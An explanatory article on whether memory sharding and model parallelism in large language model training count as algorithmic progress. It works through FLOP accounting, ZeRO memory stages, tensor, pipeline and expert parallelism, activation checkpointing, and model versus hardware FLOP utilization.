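# Do memory sharding and model parallelism count as algorithmic progress in AI?

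## What is the question, and what does a training run consume?

Memory sharding and model parallelism are techniques for training neural networks too large for a single computer chip. With sharding, each chip stores only part of the numbers that training must keep in memory. With model parallelism, the chips divide the model's calculations, either by taking different layers or by splitting the work within each layer. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, rely heavily on both.

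Algorithmic progress is the improvement of AI methods over time, as distinct from growth in the hardware that runs them. Researchers usually measure it by how much less computation a new method needs to match an old one's results, and forecasters use the measured rate to estimate how fast AI will advance. Memory sharding and model parallelism are hard to classify this way. They are software inventions, and developers could not have trained the largest models of recent years without them. But training a model with them takes about as much arithmetic as training it on a single hypothetical chip with unlimited memory. Whether they count as algorithmic progress therefore depends on what the term is used for.

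### One training step

A language model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives a probability for each possible next token. Most current models are transformers, which stack dozens of similar layers. Nearly all the arithmetic in a layer is matrix multiplication. Training repeats a short cycle, with a new batch of text each time, until the run has used all its training tokens.

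Each training step begins with the forward pass. The batch goes through the layers in order, and each layer leaves intermediate results, called activations, in memory. Comparing the model's predictions with the actual text then gives the training loss, which is the average error over the batch. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and computes a gradient for every parameter, which is how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. As these gradients accumulate in memory, one per parameter, the activations used to compute them are no longer needed and can be freed. Finally, the optimizer uses the gradients to compute new parameter values. Adam, one of the most popular optimizers, also keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square, and these stay in memory from one step to the next.

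Parameters, gradients and optimizer values together make up the model state, whose size depends almost entirely on the number of parameters. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to large-scale training from the AI company Hugging Face, explains that activations take up little memory when batches are small and texts are short, but that they grow in proportion to the batch size and more than in proportion to the length of each text. In the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model from 2020, activations needed more than five times as much memory as the parameters, according to *The Life of a Token* (2026).

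Training stores activations because the gradient of a layer depends on the values that entered it. A chip that had discarded those values would have to recompute them from the bottom of the stack, once for every layer. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of a textbook by engineers at Google DeepMind, describes the usual backward pass as already a trade of memory for computation. Storing activations makes memory use grow in proportion to the number of layers, but without them the number of operations would grow with the square of that number. For a model of 64 layers, each 8,192 numbers wide, and a batch of 4 million tokens, the chapter estimates about 84 terabytes of activations, enough to fill the memory of roughly a thousand 80-gigabyte Nvidia A100 chips.

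### Operations, chip-hours, memory and communication

The arithmetic in these steps consists of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions and multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. FLOP measure work, while FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures speed. Many writers use "FLOPs" for both, an ambiguity that *How to Scale Your Model* (Austin, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns about. A run's training compute is the total FLOP it uses.

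GPT-3's training run can be measured in both units. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) puts the run at 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips for 14.8 days, with each chip averaging 24.6 trillion FLOP/s. Multiplying chips, seconds and speed gives 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. The run also used about 3.6 million chip-hours, which is closer to what the developer pays for. The V100's peak speed, listed on its specification sheet, is 125 trillion FLOP/s, so utilization was about 20%. At full speed, the same arithmetic would have taken about three days.

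Chip-hours can thus change a great deal while the work stays the same. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021), a paper on Nvidia's training software, estimated that 1,024 of the newer A100 chips could train a model of GPT-3's size in 34 days at 140 trillion FLOP/s each. That is about 840,000 chip-hours, less than a quarter of the V100 figure. The number of operations was about a third higher, because the software recomputed activations to save memory. Chip-hours still fell because the A100 was faster and ran at around 45% utilization.

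Memory capacity is a different sort of resource because a shortage of it can stop a run, not just slow it. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* says that "if a training step doesn't fit in memory, training cannot proceed". The amount of arithmetic in a job also doesn't determine how much memory it needs. *ZeRO-Infinity* (2021), which describes a system for moving model state out of chip memory, gives the example of fine-tuning GPT-3, that is, training the finished model a little further for a special purpose. Under the best parallel methods of the day, it took 128 chips just to hold everything in memory, although 16 chips had enough computing speed to finish the job in reasonable time.

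The opposite mismatch is also possible, where a model fits in memory but would take too long to train. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the best-known form of sharding, calculated that a trillion-parameter model would fit on 1,024 chips of the time. The researchers did not try to train one, because training could have taken more than a year on those chips.

Chips that share a training step have to communicate, exchanging gradients, activations or parameters over cables and switches far slower than their internal connections. Austin and colleagues call a run "communication bound" when this traffic takes longer than the computation. Adding chips then no longer speeds up the run proportionally. The slowdown can be severe. When Rajbhandari and colleagues used an existing method to split the layers of a 40-billion-parameter model across two machines, each V100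 ran at about 5 trillion FLOP/s, under 5% of its peak. Communication adds no FLOP to the run's total, but it can leave chips idle, which increases the chip-hours the run uses.

### The 6ND rule

Nobody needs to count the operations of a run one by one. A standard approximation puts training compute at

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used it in their study of how loss falls as models, datasets and compute grow, and it has been the common currency ever since.

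The 6 comes from the matrix multiplications. Suppose a layer multiplies an activation matrix A, with one row per token, by a parameter matrix B to give an output matrix C. For every token, each parameter in B is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token. The backward pass starts from the gradient of the loss with respect to C. From this it computes the gradient with respect to B, which the optimizer uses, and the gradient with respect to A, which is used to continue the pass through the layer below. Computing each of these two gradients takes a matrix multiplication of the same size as the original, so the backward pass takes 4 FLOP per parameter per token, bringing the total to 6.

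For GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that presented the model, gives 175 billion parameters (174.6 billion before rounding) and 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.746 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP.

This agrees with the figure from chips, days and speed. The rule is also close for a more recent model. *Apertus* (2025) describes an openly published model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the developers' more detailed estimate is 6.74 × 10^24, about 7% more. The main run consumed around 6 million chip-hours. The largest runs now use far more compute, probably above 10^26 FLOP according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

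Among other things, the rule omits the arithmetic a transformer does to compare each token with the other tokens in the text. This is a small share of the total until texts become very long. For the layer width in the earlier example, it exceeds the rest of the arithmetic at around 64,000 tokens, according to *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*.

More importantly here, the rule has no term for memory, communication or time. Two runs with the same N and D get the same C, even if one uses a single chip for centuries (about 400 years for GPT-3, at the V100's measured speed) and the other uses ten thousand chips for two weeks. C is also an unreliable guide to how much memory a run needs. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a small part of the network, N counts only the parameters that each token uses. For example, *UberWeb* (2026) estimates the training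 compute of Trinity Large from its 13 billion active parameters, but the chips have to store all 400 billion.

### Efficiency gains and enabling contributions

The usual definition of algorithmic progress builds on this count of operations. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) took a level of performance that an earlier system had already reached and measured how far the FLOP needed to reach it had fallen since. Hernandez and Brown chose FLOP partly because operations, rather than memory or communication, had typically been the bottleneck in their own research. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to text, counting one algorithm as twice as good as another if it gets the same benchmark result with half the compute.

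The factor of two in that sentence is a compute-equivalent gain, a term from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), which applied it to improvements made after a model's main training. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues define it formally for training itself in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). If a new method needs only C/f(C) of compute to match the performance of an old method using C, the gain is f(C). They write it as a function of C because the gain may differ between small and large runs.

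Effective compute puts the two sources of progress into one figure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, defines it as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. With invented numbers:

- An old method needs 2 × 10^24 FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new method needs 1 × 10^24, so the gain is 2.
- A run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP with the new method then has an effective compute of 10 × 10^24 FLOP, as measured against the old one.

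By the same calculation, sharding has a compute-equivalent gain of 1, so it adds nothing to effective compute. Rajbhandari and colleagues state that their technique leaves the optimization method unchanged and does not affect how the model converges, meaning how its loss settles as training proceeds. A sharded run therefore reaches the same loss after the same number of operations as an unsharded one would. But OpenAI's researchers split GPT-3 both within its matrix multiplications and across its layers because, they write in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the larger models would otherwise have run out of memory. Without the splitting, the 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP run could not have happened at all, so there is no unsharded run whose compute could be compared with it.

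Researchers disagree about whether such techniques count as algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues define an algorithm by listing architectures, optimizers, learning-rate schedules, the balance between data and parameters, and several other things that affect what a model learns from a given amount of compute. They do not list ways of dividing the work among chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), by contrast, catalogs 36 algorithmic innovations, including more efficient ways of carrying out mathematically equivalent operations. Validating these doesn't require a large training run, since the result would be identical, but testing them at scale takes a lot of hardware.

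An efficiency multiplier is the factor by which a new method reduces the FLOP needed to reach a given result, measured by running the old and new methods and dividing their FLOP counts. An enabling contribution makes a larger run possible or practical without reducing the FLOP needed for a run of the old size. *ZeRO* gives an example of an enabling contribution. On chips with 32 gigabytes of memory, ordinary data parallelism, which puts a full copy of the model on every chip, failed above 1.4 billion parameters, while sharding allowed up to 13 billion without splitting the model's calculations. Switching to sharding would have saved no FLOP for a model of 1 billion parameters. For a model of 13 billion, no multiplier can be calculated, because ordinary data parallelism cannot train that model on those chips.

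The line between enabling a training run and multiplying its efficiency is less clear in practice, because people who run short of memory sometimes change their method instead of giving up. Kaplan and colleagues, for example, trained their models above 1 billion parameters with a different optimizer, one that stores less, because of memory constraints. They also noted that hardware limits typically lead researchers to train smaller models for longer than would be most compute-efficient. In those cases, a technique that lifts the memory limit lets researchers reach the same loss with fewer operations, so some of what looks like pure enabling is also a multiplier.

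## How do sharding and model parallelism let many chips train one model?

Training a model takes much more memory than storing it. Rajbhandari and colleagues worked out how much for the usual combination of the Adam optimizer and mixed precision, in which chips do most arithmetic on 16-bit numbers while the optimizer keeps 32-bit ones. Each parameter takes up 16 bytes:

- 2 bytes for the parameter itself
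- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 12 bytes for the optimizer's values, which are a 32-bit copy of the parameter and two 32-bit running averages

The largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has 1.5 billion parameters. The parameters alone would fit in 3 GB, but the full model state takes 24 GB. Activations for a batch of 32 texts, each about 1,000 tokens long, need another 60 GB, or about 8 GB if the software discards most of them and recomputes them in the backward pass. A temporary buffer for combining gradients can add 6 GB. This is why ordinary data parallelism couldn't train models with more than 1.4 billion parameters on 32 GB chips, no matter how many chips were used.

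### Sharding the model state

In ordinary data parallelism, each chip runs the forward and backward passes on its own part of the batch. The chips then average their gradients in an operation called an all-reduce, and each applies the same update to its copy of the model. An all-reduce usually starts with a reduce-scatter, in which the chips exchange gradients until each has the average for one slice of the parameters. In the all-gather that follows, they share these slices until every chip has all of them. For a model with Ψ parameters, each of these two operations moves about Ψ numbers per chip, so the traffic per chip is about 2Ψ for each training step.

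After the reduce-scatter, each chip already has the gradients it needs to update one slice of the model. ZeRO builds on this by making each of N chips responsible for one slice, in up to three stages:

1. Each chip keeps the optimizer's values for its own slice only. It updates that slice, and the chips then exchange updated parameters instead of averaged gradients.
2. Each chip also keeps gradients for its own slice only. As the backward pass finishes a layer, the chips send its gradients to whichever chip is responsible for them and free the memory.
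3. Each chip also keeps only its own slice of the parameters. Shortly before computing a layer, the chips fetch the parameters they lack, and they delete them again after use.

Rajbhandari and colleagues give the example of a 7.5-billion-parameter model on 64 chips:

| What the chips shard | Bytes of model state per chip | Example | Traffic per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16Ψ | 120 GB | 2Ψ |
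| Optimizer values | 4Ψ + 12Ψ/N | 31.4 GB | 2Ψ |
| Optimizer values and gradients | 2Ψ + 14Ψ/N | 16.6 GB | 2Ψ |
| Optimizer values, gradients and parameters | 16Ψ/N | 1.9 GB | 3Ψ |

When the chips shard only the optimizer values, for instance, each chip still holds 4 × 7.5 = 30 GB of parameters and gradients. Each also holds 1/64 of the 90 GB of optimizer values, or 1.4 GB.

Traffic stays at 2Ψ for the first two stages because the all-gather of parameters is as large as the all-gather of gradients it replaces. Full sharding raises traffic by 50%, to 3Ψ, because it needs two all-gathers of the parameters, one for the forward pass and one for the backward pass, as well as the reduce-scatter of the gradients. In return, memory per chip keeps falling as the number of chips grows. For a model with a trillion parameters, the 16 TB of model state comes to 16 GB on each of 1,024 chips.

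Sharding doesn't change the FLOP count, because each chip still runs its part of the batch through every parameter of the model.

Rajbhandari and colleagues implemented only the first two stages, not the sharding of parameters, and for their largest models they added tensor parallelism within each server. On 400 V100 chips, a 100-billion-parameter model ran at over 38 trillion FLOP/s per chip, about 30% of peak. They reported this as more than ten times the speed of Megatron-LM, Nvidia's training software, on its own. But Megatron-LM had to split each layer of that model across 128 chips in several servers, the kind of layout that had already slowed it severely at 40 billion parameters. It also had room for a batch of only 6 texts, compared with 800 for ZeRO. The tenfold speedup therefore reflects the older method's poor performance at that size as much as the benefits of sharding.

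In a test with a 60-billion-parameter model, saving memory also increased speed. Between 64 and 400 chips, total throughput more than doubled whenever the number of chips doubled. As chips were added, each one held a smaller slice of the model state, which left room for a larger share of the batch, and chips work more efficiently on larger pieces. Microsoft used the same software to train Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion parameters and was the largest published language model in early 2020.

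### Splitting each layer: tensor parallelism

Sharding alone does not reduce the activations each chip must store for its part of the batch, and it still requires at least one text per chip. Model parallelism avoids both limits by dividing the calculation for a single text across several chips.

Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019), in *Megatron-LM*, introduced the most widely used way of splitting a transformer layer. Part of each layer is a feed-forward block, which consists of two matrix multiplications with a simple function between them. If X stands for the incoming activations and A and B for the two parameter matrices, the block computes

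Y = GeLU(XA), then Z = YB.

GeLU acts on each number separately, leaving large positive numbers almost unchanged and bringing large negative ones close to zero.

If two chips share the block and split A by rows, each can compute only part of every number in XA. They have to add the parts together before applying GeLU, because applying it to each part and then adding gives a different result. With parts of 3 and −2, for example, GeLU of the sum is about 0.84, while the sum of the two GeLU values is about 2.95. The chips would therefore have to stop and communicate in the middle of the block.

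Shoeybi and colleagues split A by columns instead, into A₁ and A₂. Each chip then gets complete results for half of the columns and can apply GeLU on its own, giving Y₁ = GeLU(XA₁) on one chip and Y₂ = GeLU(XA₂) on the other. They split B by rows, so that each chip has the half of B that matches its half of Y. The output is

Z = Y₁B₁ + Y₂B₂,

and the chips need just one all-reduce to add the two products. The other part of a layer, the attention block, which compares tokens with one another, already consists of independent units called heads. Different chips can take different heads, again with one all-reduce at the end. Each layer thus needs two all-reduces in the forward pass and two in the backward pass.

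Chips that share a model do the same multiplications a single chip would. They also do a little extra arithmetic, because Shoeybi and colleagues had every chip repeat some small operations, such as normalizing the activations, to avoid sending the results between chips. They trained an 8.3-billion-parameter model on 512 V100s, with eight chips sharing each layer. The system ran at 76% of the speed that 512 chips would have reached if each had matched a single chip training a smaller model alone. By this comparison, splitting the work reduced the chips' potential speed by about a quarter and added almost no FLOP.

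Tensor parallelism depends on fast connections because a chip can't start the next block until the all-reduce is done. Ordinary data parallelism needs its all-reduce only once per training step and can do much of it while the backward pass runs. In the machines that Rajbhandari and colleagues used, links within a server carried 300 GB per second, compared with 12.5 GB per second between servers. Splitting a layer across more chips also leaves each chip with smaller matrices, which it multiplies less efficiently. For both reasons, engineers usually keep tensor parallelism within one server, which typically has eight chips.

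### Dividing the layers: pipeline parallelism

Pipeline parallelism gives each chip, or group of chips, a run of consecutive layers called a stage. Activations pass from one stage to the next in the forward pass, and their gradients pass back in the backward pass. This takes much less communication than tensor parallelism, as a formula in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan et al., 2021) shows. In a stage of 12 layers, each split across eight chips by tensor parallelism, every chip sends the equivalent of about 84 sets of activations for its all-reduces. Sending activations to the next stage and gradients back takes the equivalent of about two sets, however many layers the stage has.

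If a whole batch goes through the stages at once, only one stage works at any moment while the others wait. *GPipe* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) cuts the batch into microbatches, so that the second stage can work on one microbatch while the first stage starts on the next. The later stages still have to wait at the start of each batch for the first microbatch to reach them, and at the end the stages run out of work one after another.

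Let p be the number of stages and m the number of microbatches, and let each stage take time t_f for the forward pass of a microbatch and t_b for its backward pass. Without any waiting, a batch would take m(t_f + t_b). But the last stage has to wait for the first microbatch to pass through the p − 1 stages before it, and the first stage has to wait for gradients to come back through p − 1 stages. Each chip is therefore idle for (p − 1)(t_f + t_b), and the idle time as a fraction of the ideal time is

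(p − 1)/m.

With 8 stages and 32 microbatches, waiting adds 7/32, or 22%, to the time a batch would otherwise take. The batch takes as long as 39 microbatches instead of 32, so each chip is idle for 7/39, or 18%, of the total time. With only 8 microbatches, each chip is idle for almost half of the total time.

Huang and colleagues found that the time lost to waiting was almost negligible once there were at least four times as many microbatches as stages. This is better than the formula suggests, partly because their software used some of the waiting time to recompute activations. A transformer trained 3.5 times as fast on eight chips as on two when each batch was split into 32 microbatches, but only 1.3 times as fast when the batch was undivided. The maximum model size grew much more, from 282 million parameters on one processor to 83.9 billion on 128, although activation checkpointing also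 contributed to this increase.

Using more microbatches reduces the waiting, but the batch size limits how many there can be. The best batch size depends on how the model learns, each microbatch must contain at least one text, and copies of the pipeline running in parallel have to share the batch. GPipe also keeps activations for all m microbatches in memory, because it does every forward pass before the first backward pass. Later schedules alternate forward and backward passes, so a stage stores activations for at most p microbatches, though the idle time is the same.

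Narayanan and colleagues reduced the idle time itself with what they call an interleaved schedule. Instead of one block of consecutive layers, each chip takes v smaller blocks from different parts of the model. With four chips and 16 layers, for example, the first chip could have layers 1, 2, 9 and 10. Each block takes 1/v of the time, so the pipeline fills and empties faster, and the idle fraction falls to

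(1/v) × (p − 1)/m.

Two blocks per chip would cut the 22% in the example to 11%. Interleaving requires v times as much communication, because every microbatch goes round the chips v times. In tests on a model of GPT-3's size, it helped most with small batches and raised throughput by 10% or slightly more. At large batch sizes, it was slower than the ordinary schedule unless a further technique was used to reduce traffic between servers.

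### Using the methods together

Narayanan and colleagues combined tensor parallelism within servers, pipeline parallelism between servers, and data parallelism. They ran a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 A100 chips. They split each layer across eight chips, divided the layers into 64 pipeline stages, and split each batch among six copies of this arrangement. Each chip averaged 163 trillion FLOP/s, or 52% of its peak, counting recomputed operations. They measured speed without training the model to completion, which they estimated would take 84 days with 450 billion tokens.

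Besides saving memory, dividing the model lets more chips work on it at once. GPT-3's batch had about 1,500 texts, so data parallelism alone could have used only about 1,500 of the 10,000 chips in OpenAI's run, with one text each. Model parallelism can therefore shorten a run even if every chip has enough memory.

Training speed also depends heavily on how these methods are combined. When Narayanan and colleagues divided a 162-billion-parameter model among 64 chips in various ways, poor combinations ran at as little as half the speed of the best. The best combination used eight-way tensor parallelism, which matched the number of chips in each server.

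They also compared their method with ZeRO's full sharding, by then available in software, and reported a 70% advantage on models with 175 billion and 530 billion parameters. But that advantage only appeared after they doubled the number of chips while keeping the batch size the same. Before the doubling it was 6% on the smaller model and 24% on the larger. For the 175-billion-parameter model, they estimated these training times:

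| Chips | Full sharding alone | Tensor, pipeline and data parallelism |
|---|---|---|
| 384 | 90 days | 84 days |
| 768 | 74 days | 43 days |
| 1,536 | 74 days | 23 days |

With a fixed batch size, doubling the number of chips halves the arithmetic each one does. Under full sharding, though, each chip still has to fetch all the parameters twice per step, and it has less computation to overlap with that communication. Going from 768 to 1,536 chips saved no time. The comparison is a bit unfair to ZeRO, because the team tested it without tensor parallelism, although the two can be combined.

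All six runs in the table would train the same model on the same number of tokens, but they would use very different amounts of chip time. Going from 384 chips to 1,536 raises the total from about 35,000 chip-days to 114,000 with full sharding, but only from about 32,000 to 35,000 with the combined method.

### Exact and stale updates

GPipe and the schedules of Narayanan and colleagues empty the pipeline at the end of each batch before all stages update their parameters together. Every microbatch in a batch is therefore processed with the same parameters in both passes, and the update is the same as a single chip would have computed, except for rounding. Dividing a sum among chips changes the order in which floating-point numbers are added, which can change the last digits. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a large Chinese language model, describes code written to keep this order constant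 so that training calculations could be repeated bit for bit.

Emptying the pipeline causes the idle time. One way to avoid this is to keep feeding in new batches and let each stage update its parameters as soon as it has gradients, but then the parameters change while a batch is still in the pipeline. *Efficient and Robust Parallel DNN Training through Model Parallelism on Multi-GPU Platform* (2018) illustrates this with a small pipeline in which the fourth batch is processed with three versions of the parameters over its forward and backward passes. Only one version includes the update from the third batch. The other two are stale, and the paper reports that staleness makes training less stable and the results worse.

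*PipeDream* (2018) describes a partial remedy called weight stashing. Each stage saves the parameters it used in a batch's forward pass and reuses them in the backward pass. Otherwise, the computed update wouldn't be the gradient of the loss for any single set of parameters. Weight stashing makes the gradients valid within each stage, but they are still out of date. In a pipeline of n stages, the first stage works with parameters that are n steps old, the second with ones n − 1 steps old, and so on. The extra copies also take up memory, which pipelining is meant to save.

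A later version, PipeDream-2BW, keeps only two copies of the parameters and limits the delay to one step. Narayanan had worked on both systems, but he and his colleagues chose exact updates for their 2021 software. They acknowledged that stale schedules had higher throughput but warned that models trained with them might learn more slowly or end up less accurate. How much staleness harms training is still an open question. *Demystifying Pipeline Parallelism* (2026) analyzes it mathematically and compares PipeDream with an alternative in which several copies of the model train separately for a while and then average their parameters. This avoids stale parameters within the pipeline, but the copies drift apart between averages and have to wait for one another to synchronize.

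Like sharding, an exact schedule has a compute-equivalent gain of 1, but a stale schedule can have a gain below 1. If a model trained with a stale schedule needs 10% more operations to reach the same loss, but the chips get through them 30% faster, training finishes sooner and costs less even though algorithmic efficiency, measured in FLOP, has gone down.

### How developers divide sparse models now

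All these methods date from when most large language models were dense, meaning every token used every parameter. Most of the largest models whose designs are public are now mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only some of the parameters. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) lists 20 of them. Mixtral, from 2023, uses 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters for each token, or 28%. Kimi K3, released in 2026 by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses 104 billion of 2.8 trillion, or under 4%. At 16 bytes per parameter, Kimi K3's model state would take up about 45 terabytes, 27 times as much as for a dense model with the same arithmetic per token.

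Sparse models have their own form of model parallelism, called expert parallelism, in which different chips hold different experts. The experts are separate small networks within a layer, and a component called the router picks a few of them for each token. Each token's activations are sent to the chips that hold its experts, and the results come back the same way. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a report by Nvidia, explains that this works better than tensor parallelism for experts because their matrices are already small, and cutting them up further would make the chips even less efficient.

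But expert parallelism requires a lot of communication between chips. If each token goes to eight experts spread evenly over eight chips, its activations make on average seven trips to other chips and seven trips back in each expert layer, in the forward pass alone. Nvidia's engineers write that in DeepSeek-V3, whose experts are spread over several servers, this exchange can take up to 60% of training time without optimization.

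Fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), which shards all three parts of the model state, is still common for dense models. Tao and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, used it for their dense Olmo models but replaced it for sparse ones. Their FSDP setup fetched all of a layer's parameters for every microbatch, including those of experts that few tokens would use. In a test with a small model on eight chips, they added experts while keeping the computation per token nearly constant. Training slowed under the old system but stayed nearly as fast as for a dense model under the new one. They changed several components at once, so the test can't show how much of the difference was due to FSDP.

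The new system keeps each chip's parameters in place and combines expert, pipeline and data parallelism with sharding of the optimizer's values. Other teams have arrived at similar designs. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describe two generations of a sparse language model. *Dion3* (2026), a paper on optimizers, gives the layout for Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model with about a trillion parameters.

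| Model | Chips | Pipeline stages | Chips sharing a layer's experts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Groups of 256 | 16 | 16 | *Dion3* |
| A.X K1 | Nvidia H200s | 16 | 8 | *A.X K1 Technical Report* |
| A.X K2 | 512 Nvidia B200s | 8 | 8 | *A.X K2 Technical Report* |
| Olmo-core test model, 1.2 trillion parameters | 512 Nvidia B300s | 8 | 8 | Tao and colleagues |

These layouts don't use tensor parallelism, which was central to the 2021 design. Tao and colleagues didn't need it because each of their experts fits on one chip, and its all-reduces would have competed with expert parallelism for the fast links within each server. But *K2-V2* (2025), on a model unrelated to Kimi K2, describes a run that combined tensor and data parallelism. The model's developers suggest turning off pipeline parallelism when the chips have enough memory and the batch is small.

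Better hardware can reduce the need to split a model across chips. A.X K2 needed only half as many pipeline stages as A.X K1 because it was trained on newer chips with more memory, and this reduced idle time. But software choices still have large effects. Rearranging the parallel layout of A.X K1 made training about 2.7 times as fast (a 174% increase in throughput) without changing the underlying calculation. The original layout reflected the limits of the network, according to the developers.

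This matters for algorithmic progress because sparse models can reach a given loss with fewer FLOP. Tao and colleagues compare the chip-hours of sparse and dense training by multiplying the ratio of the FLOP needed, which they call algorithmic efficiency, by the ratio of the speeds at which chips perform those FLOP. In an example with invented numbers, a sparse model needs half the FLOP of a dense one but trains only 1.08 times as fast on an inefficient system and 1.67 times as fast on a better one. A FLOP-based measure would give a factor of two in both cases.

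New optimizers can depend on sharding in a similar way. The optimizer Muon works on whole parameter matrices, whereas Adam treats each parameter separately. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Muon gets more out of each training token, which is algorithmic progress in the usual sense. Ordinary ZeRO may split a matrix across chips, but Muon needs the whole gradient matrix to compute an update. DeepSeek's engineers therefore changed the sharding for DeepSeek-V4 so that each chip gets complete matrices, and they padded the chips' shares to equal size, which typically added less than 10% to memory use. For the parts of the model outside the experts, they also limited how many chips could share the work. When a run has more data-parallel chips than that limit, the extra groups repeat the same Muon updates, because this takes less memory overall than dividing the work further.

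## What do activation checkpointing and mixed precision do to the FLOP count?

Sharding and exact model parallelism leave the number of operations in a run almost unchanged. Activation checkpointing, which discards activations and recomputes them later, typically raises it by up to a third. Mixed precision keeps the number the same but makes each operation faster by using numbers with fewer bits. Both techniques' effect on measured efficiency depends on which operations one counts, and on whether a 4-bit multiplication counts as much as a 32-bit one.

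### Trading operations for memory

In *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost* (2016), Chen, Xu and colleagues developed a general checkpointing method for neural networks, based on an older idea from software for computing derivatives. They divide a network of n layers into k equal segments. During the forward pass, the chip stores only the output of each segment. During the backward pass, it works through the segments in reverse order, rerunning the forward pass through each one and keeping that segment's activations just long enough to compute the gradients.

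At any moment, the chip holds k segment outputs and the activations of n/k layers, so memory use is proportional to

k + n/k.

Activation memory is smallest when k = √n, which gives 2√n. A network of 100 layers, cut into ten segments, needs to store about 20 layers' worth of activations instead of 100. For an image-recognition network with 1,000 layers, Chen and colleagues cut memory use from 48 GB to 7 GB. The gradients are equivalent to those of ordinary training, so checkpointing doesn't affect what the model learns.

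Activation checkpointing adds one extra forward pass, which raises the 6 in the 6ND rule to 8, or by 33%. Rajbhandari and colleagues give the same figure for the extra computation needed to cut GPT-2's activations from 60 GB to about 8 GB. Chen and colleagues measured a slowdown of roughly 30%. Applying the method again inside each segment saves even more memory, but the forward passes in an n-layer network then take on the order of n log n layer computations instead of n.

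### Model FLOP and hardware FLOP

If researchers measured algorithmic efficiency in executed operations, checkpointing would appear to reduce it. A run would need 8ND operations to reach a loss that used to take 6ND, for a compute-equivalent gain of 6/8, or 0.75. For GPT-3, the count would rise from 3.14 × 10^23 to about 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP. If researchers counted only the operations the model requires, they would get 6ND with or without checkpointing, for a gain of 1. Neither count reflects the memory saved. Legislators who set thresholds in FLOP must also choose which operations to count.

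Utilization therefore has two versions. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper et al., 2022) adapts their definitions from a paper on Google's PaLM language model. Model FLOP are the operations in one forward and one backward pass, however the software carries them out. Hardware FLOP are the operations the chips actually perform. Dividing each by the time taken and by the chips' peak speed gives model FLOP utilization (MFU) and hardware FLOP utilization (HFU).

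Narayanan and colleagues reported 52% of peak for their trillion-parameter model. That figure is an HFU, and about a quarter of the operations were recomputation, so the MFU was about 39%. Some recent reports use only MFU. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) multiplies a sparse model's active parameters by 6, leaves out recomputation and reports an MFU of 21% for most of pretraining.

### Recomputing only the cheap parts

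Korthikanti and colleagues found that most of the recomputation was unnecessary. They derived a formula for the activations of one transformer layer, in bytes:

s × b × h × (34 + 5as/h),

where s is the length of each text in tokens, b the number of texts, h the width of the layer and a the number of attention heads. For GPT-3, the term 5as/h is 80, so a single text of 2,048 tokens takes up about 275 GB across all 96 layers. Full recomputation stores only the input to each layer, which replaces the bracket with 2 and brings the total down to about 5 GB, plus 3 GB for whichever layer the chip is recomputing.

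The 80 comes from the part of attention that compares tokens with one another, which produces many numbers with little arithmetic. Discarding and recomputing only these activations, which Korthikanti and colleagues call selective recomputation, saves 70% of the activation memory in GPT-3 and adds just 2.7% to the FLOP count.

"Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models" combines selective recomputation with sequence parallelism, a change to tensor parallelism. With tensor parallelism alone, every chip repeats small operations such as normalization for all tokens and stores the results. Sequence parallelism divides the tokens among the chips for these operations. This adds no traffic between chips, because they do the two halves of each all-reduce at different points. Together, the two techniques cut activation memory to about a fifth of what tensor parallelism alone requires.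 That is around twice as much as full recomputation requires.

They tested a 530-billion-parameter model on 280 A100 chips. The utilization figures for full recomputation below follow from their step times and FLOP formulas.

| | Full recomputation | Selective recomputation and sequence parallelism |
|---|---|---|
| Time per training step | 49.05 seconds | 37.83 seconds |
| HFU | about 58% | 57.0% |
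| MFU | about 43% | 56.0% |

The new software trains the same model 30% faster. MFU reflects the whole improvement, and HFU reflects none of it. Measured in executed FLOP, full checkpointing cut efficiency by a quarter and selective recomputation then recovered nearly all of that loss, which would count as algorithmic progress of about 30%. Neither technique changed efficiency measured in model FLOP.

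Extra operations can also save time. Chen and colleagues point out that checkpointing leaves room for larger batches, which use the chip more efficiently. In its 2024 model, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, recomputes several operations that take little compute. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), careful use of memory allowed the company to avoid tensor parallelism, whose overhead it considered high.

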